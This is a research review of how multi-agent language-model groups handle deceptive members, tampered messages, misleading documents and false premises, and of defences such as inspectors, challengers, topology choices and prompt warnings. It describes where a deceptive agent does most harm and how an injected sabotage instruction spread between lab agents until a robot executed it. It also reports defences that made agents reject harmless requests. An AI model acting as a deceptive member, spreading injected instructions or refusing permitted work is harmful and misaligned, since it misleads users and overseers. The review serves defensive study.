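Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found no reliable link between a model's size and its resistance to peer influence. They tested seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on recognising sarcasm, judging the sentiment of a text and answering common-sense questions. Each model answered, read one peer's opposing answer and explanation, and then answered again. Their influence score runs from 0, if the peer has no effect, to 1, if the model always switches.

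Gemma-27B nearly always gave the same answer when asked repeatedly on its own, but this certainty did not protect it from persuasion. It scored between 0.78 and 0.89 on average across the three tasks, while the smaller gpt-oss-20B scored only 0.28 on sarcasm. Overall, influence depended more on which model read the message than on which model wrote it, and small models could persuade much larger ones.

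These results conflict less with those of Nilayam and colleagues than they seem to. Model size is a poor measure of ability on a particular task, and a stronger model could prove little about a sarcastic remark to a weaker one. The peers were also honest models that happened to disagree, so the scores include good corrections as well as harmful ones.

When Qwen-72B read Llama-70B's opposing views on sarcasm, its influence score was 0.13. The score rose to 0.76 when the prompt left out Qwen-72B's own earlier answer and explanation. Llama-70B scored 0.53 either way. Keeping each agent's earlier reasoning in its prompt takes few tokens and may help some models hold their position, though it could also make them hold on to their mistakes.

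Resistance alone is a poor goal, because a model that resists wrong answers may also resist right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six invented peers, without reasons. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 percent of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4 percent. But when all six gave the right answer, Qwen corrected 98.2 percent of its mistakes and Gemma only 5.0 percent. Gemma changed its answers much less often than Qwen in both cases, and there is no sign that it could tell good answers from bad ones. Asking the models to reflect before giving a final answer made them less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong.

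Across the four models, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose from 15.6 percent when their peers were split to 62.9 percent when their peers all agreed on a wrong answer. The share of mistakes they corrected rose only from 32.7 to 51.5 percent when their peers all agreed on the right answer. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but they note that the mistakes were probably on harder questions, where a bare answer helps less. Six peers who agree also put more pressure on a model than one deceptive member can.

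Evidence on the newest models is limited and mixed. Agents were hard to sway in Qian's debates, which mostly used GPT-5.6 models. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol agents against three deceptive members rather than one, and the agents lost most of their right answers under a method that relies on reported confidence. A recent model can evidently still lose right answers if the protocol gives false messages enough weight.

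### Resistance through compromise

A deceptive member does little harm in some groups. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models discussed freely for four rounds and then voted. Teams with one member instructed to sabotage the result did almost as well as honest teams. The researchers attribute this to the members' tendency to compromise between all the views they read, which limits the influence of any single view.

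The same habit of averaging views makes honest teams less accurate. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 percent lower than their best member, even though some included strong models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the teams which member was the expert helped only a little, because the others still averaged its view with their own, and larger teams gave its view even less weight. Averaging therefore makes a team more robust to a deceptive member but less accurate on questions where one member knows better than the rest. To avoid this loss, the members would have to judge the expert's argument on its merits, or use a check like those described earlier to tell it from a false one.

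## How the pattern of communication changes the damage

In most of the debates described so far, every member read every other member's answer. A group can also pass answers along a chain, let each member read only a few of them, or have one member compare the others' answers. The pattern determines who reads a wrong answer, which other answers those readers see with it, and how many members can still correct it.

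### Following one wrong answer

Suppose five agents work on the earlier coat problem, in which the right answer is $75. One agent argues for $80, and the other four would answer $75 on their own. One answer delivered to one reader counts as one message.

In a chain, the agents work in turn, each reads only its predecessor's answer, and the last one answers for the group. If the second agent argues for $80 and the third accepts it, the third passes $80 on in its own words, and the fourth never sees that the first had $75. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes errors spreading from agent to agent in this way in real chain workflows. If each reader accepts the error half the time and a single correction ends it, the error gets past three readers in 12.5 percent of cases. An error by the fourth agent has only one reader to get past, so it survives in 50 percent.

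In a full exchange, each of the other four agents reads one answer of $80 and three of $75 in round 1. The wrong agent keeps its own vote, so $80 wins only if at least two others switch to it. If one switches in round 1, two agents argue for $80 in round 2.

In a ring, one kind of sparse exchange, only the wrong agent's two neighbours read $80 in round 1. The other two read it in round 2 only if a neighbour has adopted it.

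In a simple hierarchy, four workers answer alone and a fifth agent compares their answers. If one worker argues for $80, the other workers never see that argument, and the fifth agent sees it next to three answers of $75.

| Arrangement | Calls | Messages | First readers of the wrong answer | The group is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 4 | 1 | every later agent accepts it |
| Full exchange, two rounds | 15 | 40 | 4 | at least two others accept it |
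| Ring, two rounds | 15 | 20 | 2 | at least two others accept it |
| Four workers and a comparer | 5 | 4 | 1 | the comparer accepts it |

The best arrangement depends on how persuasive the wrong answer is. If each reader accepts it 10 percent of the time, the group is wrong after one round in 5 percent of full exchanges, 1 percent of rings and 10 percent of hierarchies. If each reader accepts it half the time, the figures are 69, 25 and 50 percent, making the full exchange the worst of the three. The ring's advantage is uncertain because its members see only one right answer next to the wrong one, while members of a full exchange see three. If that raised the ring members' acceptance rate from 10 to 30 percent, the ring would be wrong in 9 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for the full exchange.

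### One faulty agent in six systems

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two chains, two hierarchies and two flat systems, in which agents talk back and forth as equals. One of the hierarchies had two debaters and a judge. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging which of two texts is better. In each run, the researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by altering its messages before they reached the other agents. The table gives average scores out of 100.

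| Model and fault | Chains | Flat systems | Hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, none | 55.6 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, rewritten instructions | 38.2 | 43.9 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5, altered messages | 38.3 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, none | 67.2 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 30.1 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o, altered messages | 44.1 | 60.5 | 64.0 |
| Average fall | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

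Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' small losses to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of an answer. But the systems also differ in their prompts, roles and number of agents, and the researchers rewrote some prompts to fit new tasks. Two of the systems, one chain and one flat, could only do programming tasks, where errors did the most damage.

Comparing the systems on programming alone removes the difference in tasks. With GPT-3.5 and altered messages, the two chains lost 23 and 35 points, the two flat systems 33 and 30, and the two hierarchies 9 and 23. On average, the hierarchies still lost the least, but the chains lost no more than the flat systems. One chain lost 23 points, the same as one of the hierarchies.

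Huang and colleagues also built two four-agent groups that differed mainly in who talked to whom. On the arithmetic problems, the group with a leader and three workers scored 36% without faults and 30% or 28% with them. The group in which all agents talked to each other scored 28% without faults and 20% or 16% with them. With only 50 problems in the test, the two groups' losses differed by just one or two problems, which could easily be chance.

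A hierarchy is also less robust when the fault is near the top. In one of the hierarchies, a faulty solver lowered arithmetic accuracy from 28 to 20 percent. Accuracy fell to 14 percent when the solver and critic were both faulty, and to 12 percent when the solver and planner were. When the faults came from rewritten instructions, a faulty solver and planner lowered accuracy to 2 percent.

### The same model in five arrangements

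In *Corrupting Ties* (November 2026), Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues separated structure from prompts and roles more cleanly. They had five copies of one model make the same yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000. They replaced selected answers with sexist ones, always "true" for men and "false" for women, and gave a stereotyped reason for each. Then they counted how many later decisions differed from those in a run without the replacements.

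With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first answer in a chain changed about 25 percent of the second agent's decisions. In a full exchange, replacing the answers of up to three of the five agents changed few decisions, and replacing four changed about 12 percent. The researchers also tested a star. In this pattern, a central agent answers first, four others respond to it, and the central agent then decides. Replacing the central agent's first answer changed 27 percent of the others' decisions and 22 percent of its own final ones. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents changed almost nothing.

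Errors near the end of a chain did more damage, as in the coat example. With Gemma-4-26B, replacing the first agent's answer changed 17 percent of later decisions on average, and replacing the fourth agent's changed 30 percent. Many of the changes went against the planted bias, though, so a changed decision isn't necessarily worse.

The full exchange had two advantages in this test. It used 15 calls, compared with 5 for the chain, and the replaced agents went back to answering normally before the final vote. A deceptive member would instead repeat its claim and vote for it. The planted reasons were also crude, and a subtler argument might have persuaded more agents.

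### Challengers and inspectors

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. A "challenger" is an ordinary agent whose instructions also let it dispute what it receives. An "inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors before passing it on. The table shows programming scores for a three-agent chain of an analyst, a coder and a tester, all running GPT-3.5.

| Remedy | No fault | Rewritten instructions | Altered messages |
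|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challengers | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With rewritten instructions, the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 lost points, the 96.4 percent that Huang and colleagues highlight. Challengers alone recovered 83 percent.

The study doesn't report the number of calls, but the designs imply it. Challengers need only a few more lines of instructions, plus further calls when a challenge leads to a revision. An inspector needs one call per message it checks, so a single pass through the three-agent chain takes five calls instead of three. In a two-round debate among five agents, an inspector that checked each answer once before the others read it would add ten calls to the usual fifteen. Challengers are therefore the better first choice when calls are limited. An inspector can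 also alter everything the other agents read, so a deceptive one could do more harm than the fault it was meant to catch.

Neither remedy is sure to catch an error that comes with a false assurance. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the agents accepted faulty code when a comment marked the bug as corrected, but found the error when the comment was absent.

### One deceptive agent in a layered group

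Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested mixture-of-agents, which did well at equal compute on questions without misleading input. Their version had two layers of three agents, plus one agent that combined the answers, so each question took seven calls and twelve messages.

On AlpacaEval, a judge model compares answers to open-ended questions with those of GPT-4. The honest group won 49.2 percent of these comparisons, after an adjustment for length, while its combining model alone won 38.1 percent. With one deceptive agent in the second layer, the group won 37.9 percent, so its six extra calls gave no improvement over the combining model alone.

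The damage was greater when members depended on each other for information. In a reading test, the combining agent couldn't see the passage, and each of the other agents in a layer had a different part of it. One deceptive agent cut accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 percent. When all the other agents had the whole passage, and a different model combined their arguments, accuracy fell only from 97.4 to 87.8 percent. Wolf and colleagues had told the honest agents the right answers, so the high scores without a deceptive agent mean little, but the drops show how far a false argument can outweigh true ones.

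Deceptive agents also did more harm at the start. Accuracy was 23.2 percent with three of them in the first layer and 64.2 percent with three in the second. Those in the second layer had read honest arguments first, which weakened their deception. When deceptive agents couldn't see those arguments, they did more harm the closer they were to the combining agent.

The defence that used the least computation worked best on the reading test. A program sorts the second layer's three messages into two groups by similarity and drops the smaller group. This raised accuracy from 44 to 82 percent without another call to a language model. Another defence calls the combining agent once for every possible selection of messages and takes a vote. It makes thirteen calls in all but reached only 61 percent. Sorting by similarity fails if two deceptive agents agree, because the program then drops the honest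 agent's message.

### The order in which an agent reads answers

Even in a full exchange, some messages have more influence because of their place in the prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, ran one-round debates among ten agents and changed only the order of the answers. Putting the right answers last, a method they call "Truth Last", raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4 to 81.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 41.2 to 64.0 percent for Qwen2.5-3B.

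Wrong answers also had more influence when they came last. In a test on three questions, the researchers showed a model 40 right answers followed by a growing number of wrong ones. About 20 wrong answers at the end were enough to shift accuracy by 50 percent. A deceptive member whose message always comes last therefore has an advantage over the other members.

Truth Last requires knowing the right answers, so Zhang and colleagues' practical version puts the most common answer last instead. It improved debates by at most 9.6 points and didn't always beat a plain vote. With Qwen2.5-3B on the logic puzzles, the vote scored 54.0 percent and the reordered debate scored 50.0 percent.

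It is unclear whether stronger models are less sensitive to order. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that the sensitivity persists or grows with scale, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it shrinks. On a geometry test, Qwen2.5-7B and the stronger Qwen-plus both scored about 65 percent in ordinary debates, but Truth Last added 11.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and only 4.4 for Qwen-plus. Either way, shuffling the answers before each round is a sensible precaution, because it takes no extra calls, was about as accurate as a fixed order, and prevents any one member's answer from always coming last.

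### When more links help

Some studies find that more communication makes a group more robust, and others find that it spreads errors, but the two sets of studies mostly look at different kinds of error.

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied random failures. In every round, each agent had a probability p of giving a random answer, and the group voted after two rounds of revision. The resilience score is the average accuracy over all values of p from 0 to 1, divided by the accuracy without failures. A group whose accuracy never falls scores 1, and one whose accuracy falls linearly to zero scores 0.5.

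In 30 random networks, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. In networks the researchers optimised, the number of agents mattered more than the number of links. On competition mathematics, ten agents scored 0.813 with 10 links and 0.806 with 30, while twenty agents with 60 links scored 0.853. Doubling the agents also doubled the calls, from 30 to 60. A hierarchy with several levels was more resilient than a centralised network with the same number of agents and links.

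Random answers are easy to outvote because they seldom agree and come without arguments. A persuasive falsehood is different, since every link gives it another reader to convince. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, describe its spread with a formula from epidemiology. One misled agent misleads on average

R = q × τ × k

others, where k is its number of links, τ is the exposure that each link provides, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error and passes it on. If R is below 1, the error tends to die out.

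Accuracy also requires a minimum number of links. In one of the paper's examples, every answer is right 65 percent of the time, independently of the others, and each agent takes a majority of its own answer and its neighbours'. An agent then needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90 percent of the time. If τ is 0.12 and q is one third, R stays below 1 with up to 24 links, so 16 to 24 links per agent meet both conditions. If the falsehood is twice as persuasive, the maximum falls to 12 links, and no network meets both.

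The result changes if a sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers. Each extra link then weakens the others, and R no longer depends on the number of links. Ordinary debates are closer to the case where influence is not divided, because a program copies the full answer into every reader's prompt.

Niu and colleagues tested the formula with six copies of grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions. A false claim convinced an average of 0.67 direct neighbours when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, which is one third of the neighbours each time. However, the prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the agents followed the more reliable one. The test confirms that more links expose more agents to a false claim, but it doesn't measure how persuasive false arguments are.

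A designer who mainly expects random failures should therefore add agents and keep them well connected. If persuasive falsehoods are more likely, fewer links are safer and also save tokens on clean questions. But filtering out suspicious messages can split a very sparse network in two. Niu and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors and still passed on useful information.

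### What a central member saves and risks

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared central coordination with other arrangements on longer tasks, such as financial analysis, web research and software repair. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each about the same number of reasoning tokens.

| Arrangement | Success | Extra turns | Error amplification |
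|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Peers in debate | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and peer exchange | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many answers are wrong, so it is weaker evidence for a central coordinator than it may seem. When Kim and colleagues compared how often tasks failed, groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification also didn't predict success by itself once the analysis included their other measures of coordination. The results don't count against voting either, because a program joined the independent agents' outputs together without a vote.

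The coordinator didn't save turns here either, because it directed the others over several rounds. The coat example needs 4 messages instead of 40 because its central member reads each answer once. That member also can't mislead the workers, who finish before it writes anything, whereas the centre of Chataigner and colleagues' star wrote first and influenced everyone.

A comparer can still give a wrong final answer, and the risk is greater if a deceptive member can choose its own role. Suppose one of five agents is deceptive, and an honest comparer is right 90 percent of the time when one of its workers is deceptive. If the comparer is chosen at random, it is honest four times out of five, and the group is right 72 percent of the time. The earlier five-agent vote with one deceptive member uses the same number of calls and is right 65 percent of the time. But if the deceptive member can make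 itself the comparer, the hierarchy is never right, while the vote stays at 65 percent. Drawing the comparer at random for each question prevents the deceptive member from choosing that role and requires no extra calls.

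## Misleading material that reaches every member

Limiting which members see each other's answers protects a group when an error starts with one member. It can't help when the question itself contains a false statement or when every member reads the same wrong document, because all the members can then make the same mistake even if none of them is deceptive.

Suppose such a falsehood leaves each member only a 40 percent chance of being right on a two-option question. As in the earlier example for Condorcet's theorem, a majority of five independent members is right only 31.7 percent of the time, less often than one member alone. With eleven members, the figure falls to about 25 percent.

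In practice, a falsehood misleads a model more often on some questions than on others. If members are right 70 percent of the time on half the questions and 10 percent on the other half, they average 40 percent, and a majority vote among five members raises this to 42.3 percent. Adding more votes cannot raise it above 50 percent, because members are usually wrong on half the questions.

Debate can recover part of the loss. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* compared three-agent debates with votes among three agents that had read the same false passages. When two or three agents were misled, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points, though one of the three models tested gained on only some tasks. Some misled agents probably still doubted the passage and gave the others reasons to doubt it. When all three agents were misled, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a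 single answer from an agent that hadn't read the passage. The debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the votes.

A remedy that needed less computation was to add one sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with a vote. It did not clearly lower accuracy when the passage was true. In groups with one misled agent, the researchers also tried a verifier that listed unsupported claims before the vote. The verifier required an extra model call and never raised accuracy, perhaps because the agents had already stated their answers.

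*The Consensus Trap* (2026) reports a larger recovery in groups where three of five members were corrupted. With Llama-3.3-70B, voting scored 11.1 percent on algebra problems, while members that built up their reasoning together scored 68.5 percent. But two members in these groups were uncorrupted, and there are none when everyone starts from the same false material.

### False premises in the question

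*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested questions such as why the Northern Irish politician David Trimble received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999. He received it in 1998. The researchers wrote several versions of each question from the same facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered about 75 percent of the accurate versions correctly, 45 percent of those that contradicted themselves, 25 percent of those with several errors and 15 percent of those with a single false premise. The model had often learned the relevant facts but didn't use them to challenge the question.

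A general warning worked less reliably for false premises than for documents. When the prompt included a note that the question might contain errors, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 12 to 43 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B's stayed at 12 percent and Gemma3-12B's rose only from 0 to 1 percent.

The researchers' own method, DEDUCE, examines the question before answering it:

1. **Detect.** The model splits the question into separate claims, judges whether each is true and whether any conflict, and summarises the errors.
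2. **Devise.** A generator proposes how to correct them. A reviewer looks for missed errors and unjustified corrections, and an arbiter decides if the two can't agree.
3. **Correct.** The model points out the errors, gives the right facts and answers the corrected question.

The same model plays every role and does not look anything up. The table gives accuracy on MisFactQA, a set of questions with false premises, contradictions or both.

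| Model | Direct answer | Worked examples in the prompt | DEDUCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 49.4% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 24.2% | 36.2% | 57.8% |

Copies of one model can help here because they do different jobs. Five voters all try to explain why Trimble won in 1999, while the Detect step checks whether Trimble won that year. Finding the error isn't enough on its own, though. Without the Devise step, Llama's accuracy fell from 70.0 to 44.8 percent.

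The researchers also varied the number of exchanges between the generator and the reviewer from zero to three. One exchange was better than none, and the best results usually came within two. On FalseQA, another set of false-premise questions, accuracy levelled off after two or three. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that further discussion can add noise or new errors.

Judging by its prompts, DEDUCE needs at least six calls per question with one exchange, and seven if the arbiter steps in. Its gain over worked examples, which need only one call, ranges from 6 points for Llama to almost 22 for Gemma. The study doesn't compare DEDUCE with other methods at an equal number of calls, and its main results don't separately report how often DEDUCE objects to a true premise.

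### Wording that suggests an answer

A question can also mislead through its wording. Kim and Torr give the example of MSG, a flavour enhancer. A model tends to list risks when asked which health risks of MSG scientists have proven, and to defend MSG when asked which studies confirm that it is safe. They call this confirmation bias, and measured it by the share of questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral wording and two opposite slants.

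Debate among four copies lowered this share in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral 7B's share fell from 29.9 to 12.1 percent. Nearly all the debate scores on this test are multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the debates covered only about 99 of its 789 usable questions. A drop is still plausible, because every copy reads the same slanted wording and then sees the others agree with it.

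Kim and Torr's alternative, MoLaCE, is meant to give one model the benefit of several viewpoints. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in slant, record the model's internal activations at a middle layer, and average the differences to get a direction v. While the model answers, the program adds αv to the activations, using seven values of α from −3 to 3. This produces seven variants of the model, some pushed towards the slant and others away from it. The program averages their probabilities for each next token, using weights that depend on how closely the question matches v.

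MoLaCE raised the share of questions answered correctly under all three wordings in eight of the nine combinations. For Mistral on TruthfulQA, the share rose from 29.9 to 59.1 percent. In the ninth combination, Llama on exam questions, it fell from 59.0 to 49.9 percent. The variants differ only in the upper half of the network, so one answer should take about as much computation as four ordinary answers, while the debate needs at least eight. The method requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

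*Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) found a similar limit on debate among copies when every member received harmful requests. The study scored the toxicity of responses from 0 to 1. For a Llama-2 model without safety training that was instructed to be harmful, toxicity fell from 0.62 to 0.43 after two rounds of debate with a safety-trained model. Debate with a copy of itself reduced it only to about 0.53, the same as revising alone. The safety-trained model's toxicity rose from 0.28 to 0.36 when it debated the harmful model.

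### Giving each member a different document

When the falsehood is in one of several documents, the group can restore some independence by dividing the documents among its members. Suppose one of five documents is false and each of five members reads a different one. If the misled member is right 40 percent of the time and the others 70 percent, the majority is right 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent when all five are misled. Members may do worse with only one document to read, but if the other four are right 60 percent of the time, the majority is still right 61.3 percent of the time.

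In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a debate method called MADAM-RAG on this idea. Each agent answers from its own document, and an aggregator summarises and reconciles the answers. The agents then read the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three passes in all.

They also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each, 1.7 of them false or irrelevant. Many questions have more than one valid answer. For example, Michael Jordan's birth year is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, while an altered document gives 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one, so following the majority of documents isn't enough. FaithEval, the other test in the table, has conflicting documents but one right answer per question.

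| Model | FaithEval, no documents | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

GPT-4o-mini did worse on FaithEval with all the documents in one prompt than with none. Dividing the documents helped every model, but the gains on RAMDocs were small.

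With n documents, each pass takes n + 1 calls. For RAMDocs that is about 6.5 calls per pass and 20 for three passes, compared with one for a single prompt. On FaithEval, the later passes added 5.3 points of Llama's 15.8-point gain, so the first pass produced two thirds of the gain with a third of the maximum number of calls. The amount of reading rises less steeply than the number of calls. Models read each document three times over three passes, while five voters given all the documents would read each one five times.

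#### Later tests of divided reading

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) got much weaker results from a new implementation of MADAM-RAG. Korn added one false passage to a collection of Wikipedia text and tested four designs, all running GPT-5-mini, on 921 questions. The last column of the table covers questions that a design had answered correctly before Korn added the false passage, and for which it then retrieved that passage.

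| Design | Accuracy without the false passage | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with ten passages | 92.0% | 49.3% |
| One agent that runs its own searches | 92.4% | 14.9% |
| One model that sorts through about 2,600 passages with code | 91.5% | 16.1% |
| MADAM-RAG with ten passages | 56.6% | 44.7% |

MADAM-RAG gave no definite answer to 41.4 percent of questions even without the false passage. Korn cautions that this version used a different model from the original and showed agents each other's full responses instead of a summary. The choice of questions may also matter, because it guaranteed only that at least one of the ten passages contained the right answer. Several agents may therefore have had no useful evidence to weigh against the false passage.

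Dividing the passages among agents seemed to reduce the effect of a more manipulative document, which dismissed other sources as outdated. The document raised the rate of false answers from 49 to 82 percent with a single prompt, but MADAM-RAG's rate stayed at about 45 percent. Only one of its agents received the document.

A successor, *X-MADAM-RAG* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026), depends heavily on how well each agent reads its document. A model extracts an answer from each Chinese or English document, and a program then groups the matching answers. The system scored 96.7 percent when the documents used stock phrases such as "the answer is", but 30 percent when the wording was more natural. A single prompt scored 65 percent on the natural versions. When the researchers supplied the correct extractions, the rest of the system made no mistakes. The tests used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and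 a stronger one might do better.

Members with one document each also can't combine facts from two. *PRA-RAG* (2026) instead uses every possible group of n documents out of K. If ε of the documents are false, the number of groups containing at least one of them is at most

C(K, n) − C(K − ε, n),

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from K. With ten documents in groups of three, one false document affects 36 of the 120 groups, but two affect 64, which is a majority. Larger groups support more reasoning across documents but spread each falsehood further, and answering separately from all 120 would take 120 calls.

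### Showing the members that sources conflict

A group can also use disagreement between sources without dividing the sources. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) studied debates whose agents share a memory of facts from past conversations. They planted a false fact that contradicted a true one and carried a later date. In one version, the memory gave the agents only its top-ranked fact. In the other, it gave them both facts, with their sources and trust scores.

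Each version used seven calls and about 11,500 tokens per question. Showing the conflict raised the average score from 0.116 to 0.456, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely an answer's words match the right answer. Successful deceptions fell from 22 to 7 out of 122. The gain was much smaller when the memory searched fewer facts, because most contradictions then never reached the agents.

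Filtering facts before storing them made the results worse. The filter treated facts about familiar names as reliable, which favoured the planted falsehoods, and it marked some true facts as out of date. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) likewise found that when a model was asked directly which conflicting passages to remove, it discarded too much useful evidence, and that locating the contradictions step by step preserved more.

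### Matching the remedy to the falsehood

Adding more copies of the same model does little to correct any of these falsehoods, whether the copies vote or debate. Dividing the documents among the agents works only if some of the documents are reliable and the agents can read them well. It doesn't help when the question contains a false premise, because every member still reads the same question. In that case, the group needs to check the premise before answering. Copies of one model can do this if the model knows the relevant fact. Otherwise, they need an outside source, such as a search or a database.

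For misleading documents, a warning in the prompt is the obvious first step because it takes no extra calls. Results from Korn's searching agent suggest that looking for more evidence is a good second step. The agent adopted the false answer less than a third as often as the single prompt did, but took a median of 11.0 seconds per question instead of 6.4. Additional documents aren't always independent evidence, though. If three agents each read a different article based on the same mistaken press release, they may all vote for the same error, so the group should divide the evidence by original source where it can.

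## What protection costs when no member is deceptive

Protection against deception has drawbacks on every question, even when no member of the group is deceptive. The most obvious is extra model calls, such as those for peer scoring. Protection can also delay or prevent agreement and make agents reject true messages. Even a short warning in the prompt, which adds no calls, can have both of these effects.

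### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested how well groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents settle on one number when no number is better than any other. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a reason, reads theirs, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all its honest members then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

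In 600 runs without a deceptive member, 41.6 percent of the groups succeeded. The rate was 67.4 percent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 percent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. A program that gave everyone the first agent's number would have succeeded every time, so the difficulty came from leaving the agreement to the models.

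Some prompts warned that the group might contain members trying to prevent agreement. The Qwen3-14B groups succeeded in 59.1 percent of runs with this warning and 75.4 percent without it, and they took about half as long without it. But the prompt without the warning also assured the agents that everyone was honest, so the assurance may explain part of the difference.

Failed runs also used the most computation. Each agent makes two calls per round, one to propose a number and one to vote, so eight agents that run out of time after 50 rounds have made 800 calls without producing an answer.

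Berdoz and colleagues added one to four deceptive members to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number. Even one deceptive member sharply reduced the success rate. Most of the failed groups ran out of time, and few stopped on an invalid result. The voting rule contributes to these timeouts. With four deceptive members, the group of twelve needs eight votes to stop, so if the deceptive members never vote to stop, all eight honest agents have to.

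The experiment is weaker evidence about deceptive members that argue for a particular wrong answer, because its deceptive members were instructed to prevent agreement and won if time ran out. Each also had to send the same message to every agent, so the experiment did not test telling different agents different things.

### Never finishing and finishing wrongly

Engineers who build computer networks distinguish liveness failures, in which the system never finishes, from safety failures, in which it finishes with a wrong result. A group of models that never finishes wastes time and computation, but its user knows there is no answer and can ask someone else, whereas nothing alerts the user to a wrong answer.

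A wrong answer is usually worse than never finishing when the answer leads to something irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting records. Never finishing can be worse when delay causes harm. For example, if a group has to decide whether to shut down an overheating machine, a timeout has the same effect as deciding to leave it running.

Suppose an unprotected group gets 90 percent of questions right and 10 percent wrong. With protection, it gets 73 percent right and 2 percent wrong, and never finishes the other 25 percent. Protection removes 8 wrong answers per hundred questions and adds 25 missing ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as a missing one.

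A debate can avoid some of this loss by saving its first answers. If time runs out, a program can return the round 0 vote, marked as unsettled, without calling a model again.

### Rejecting harmless requests

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how defences against malicious instructions affect cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different jobs. After work began, they sent one agent an instruction meant to sabotage the laboratory. Agents that accepted it often passed it on in their own words, until one of them told the laboratory's robot to carry it out.

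The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added general safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave every agent a false memory of having handled a different malicious request safely. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the instruction from spreading.

To measure cooperation, they gave six unusual but harmless requests to agents with ordinary work histories. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

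| Defence | Runs without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

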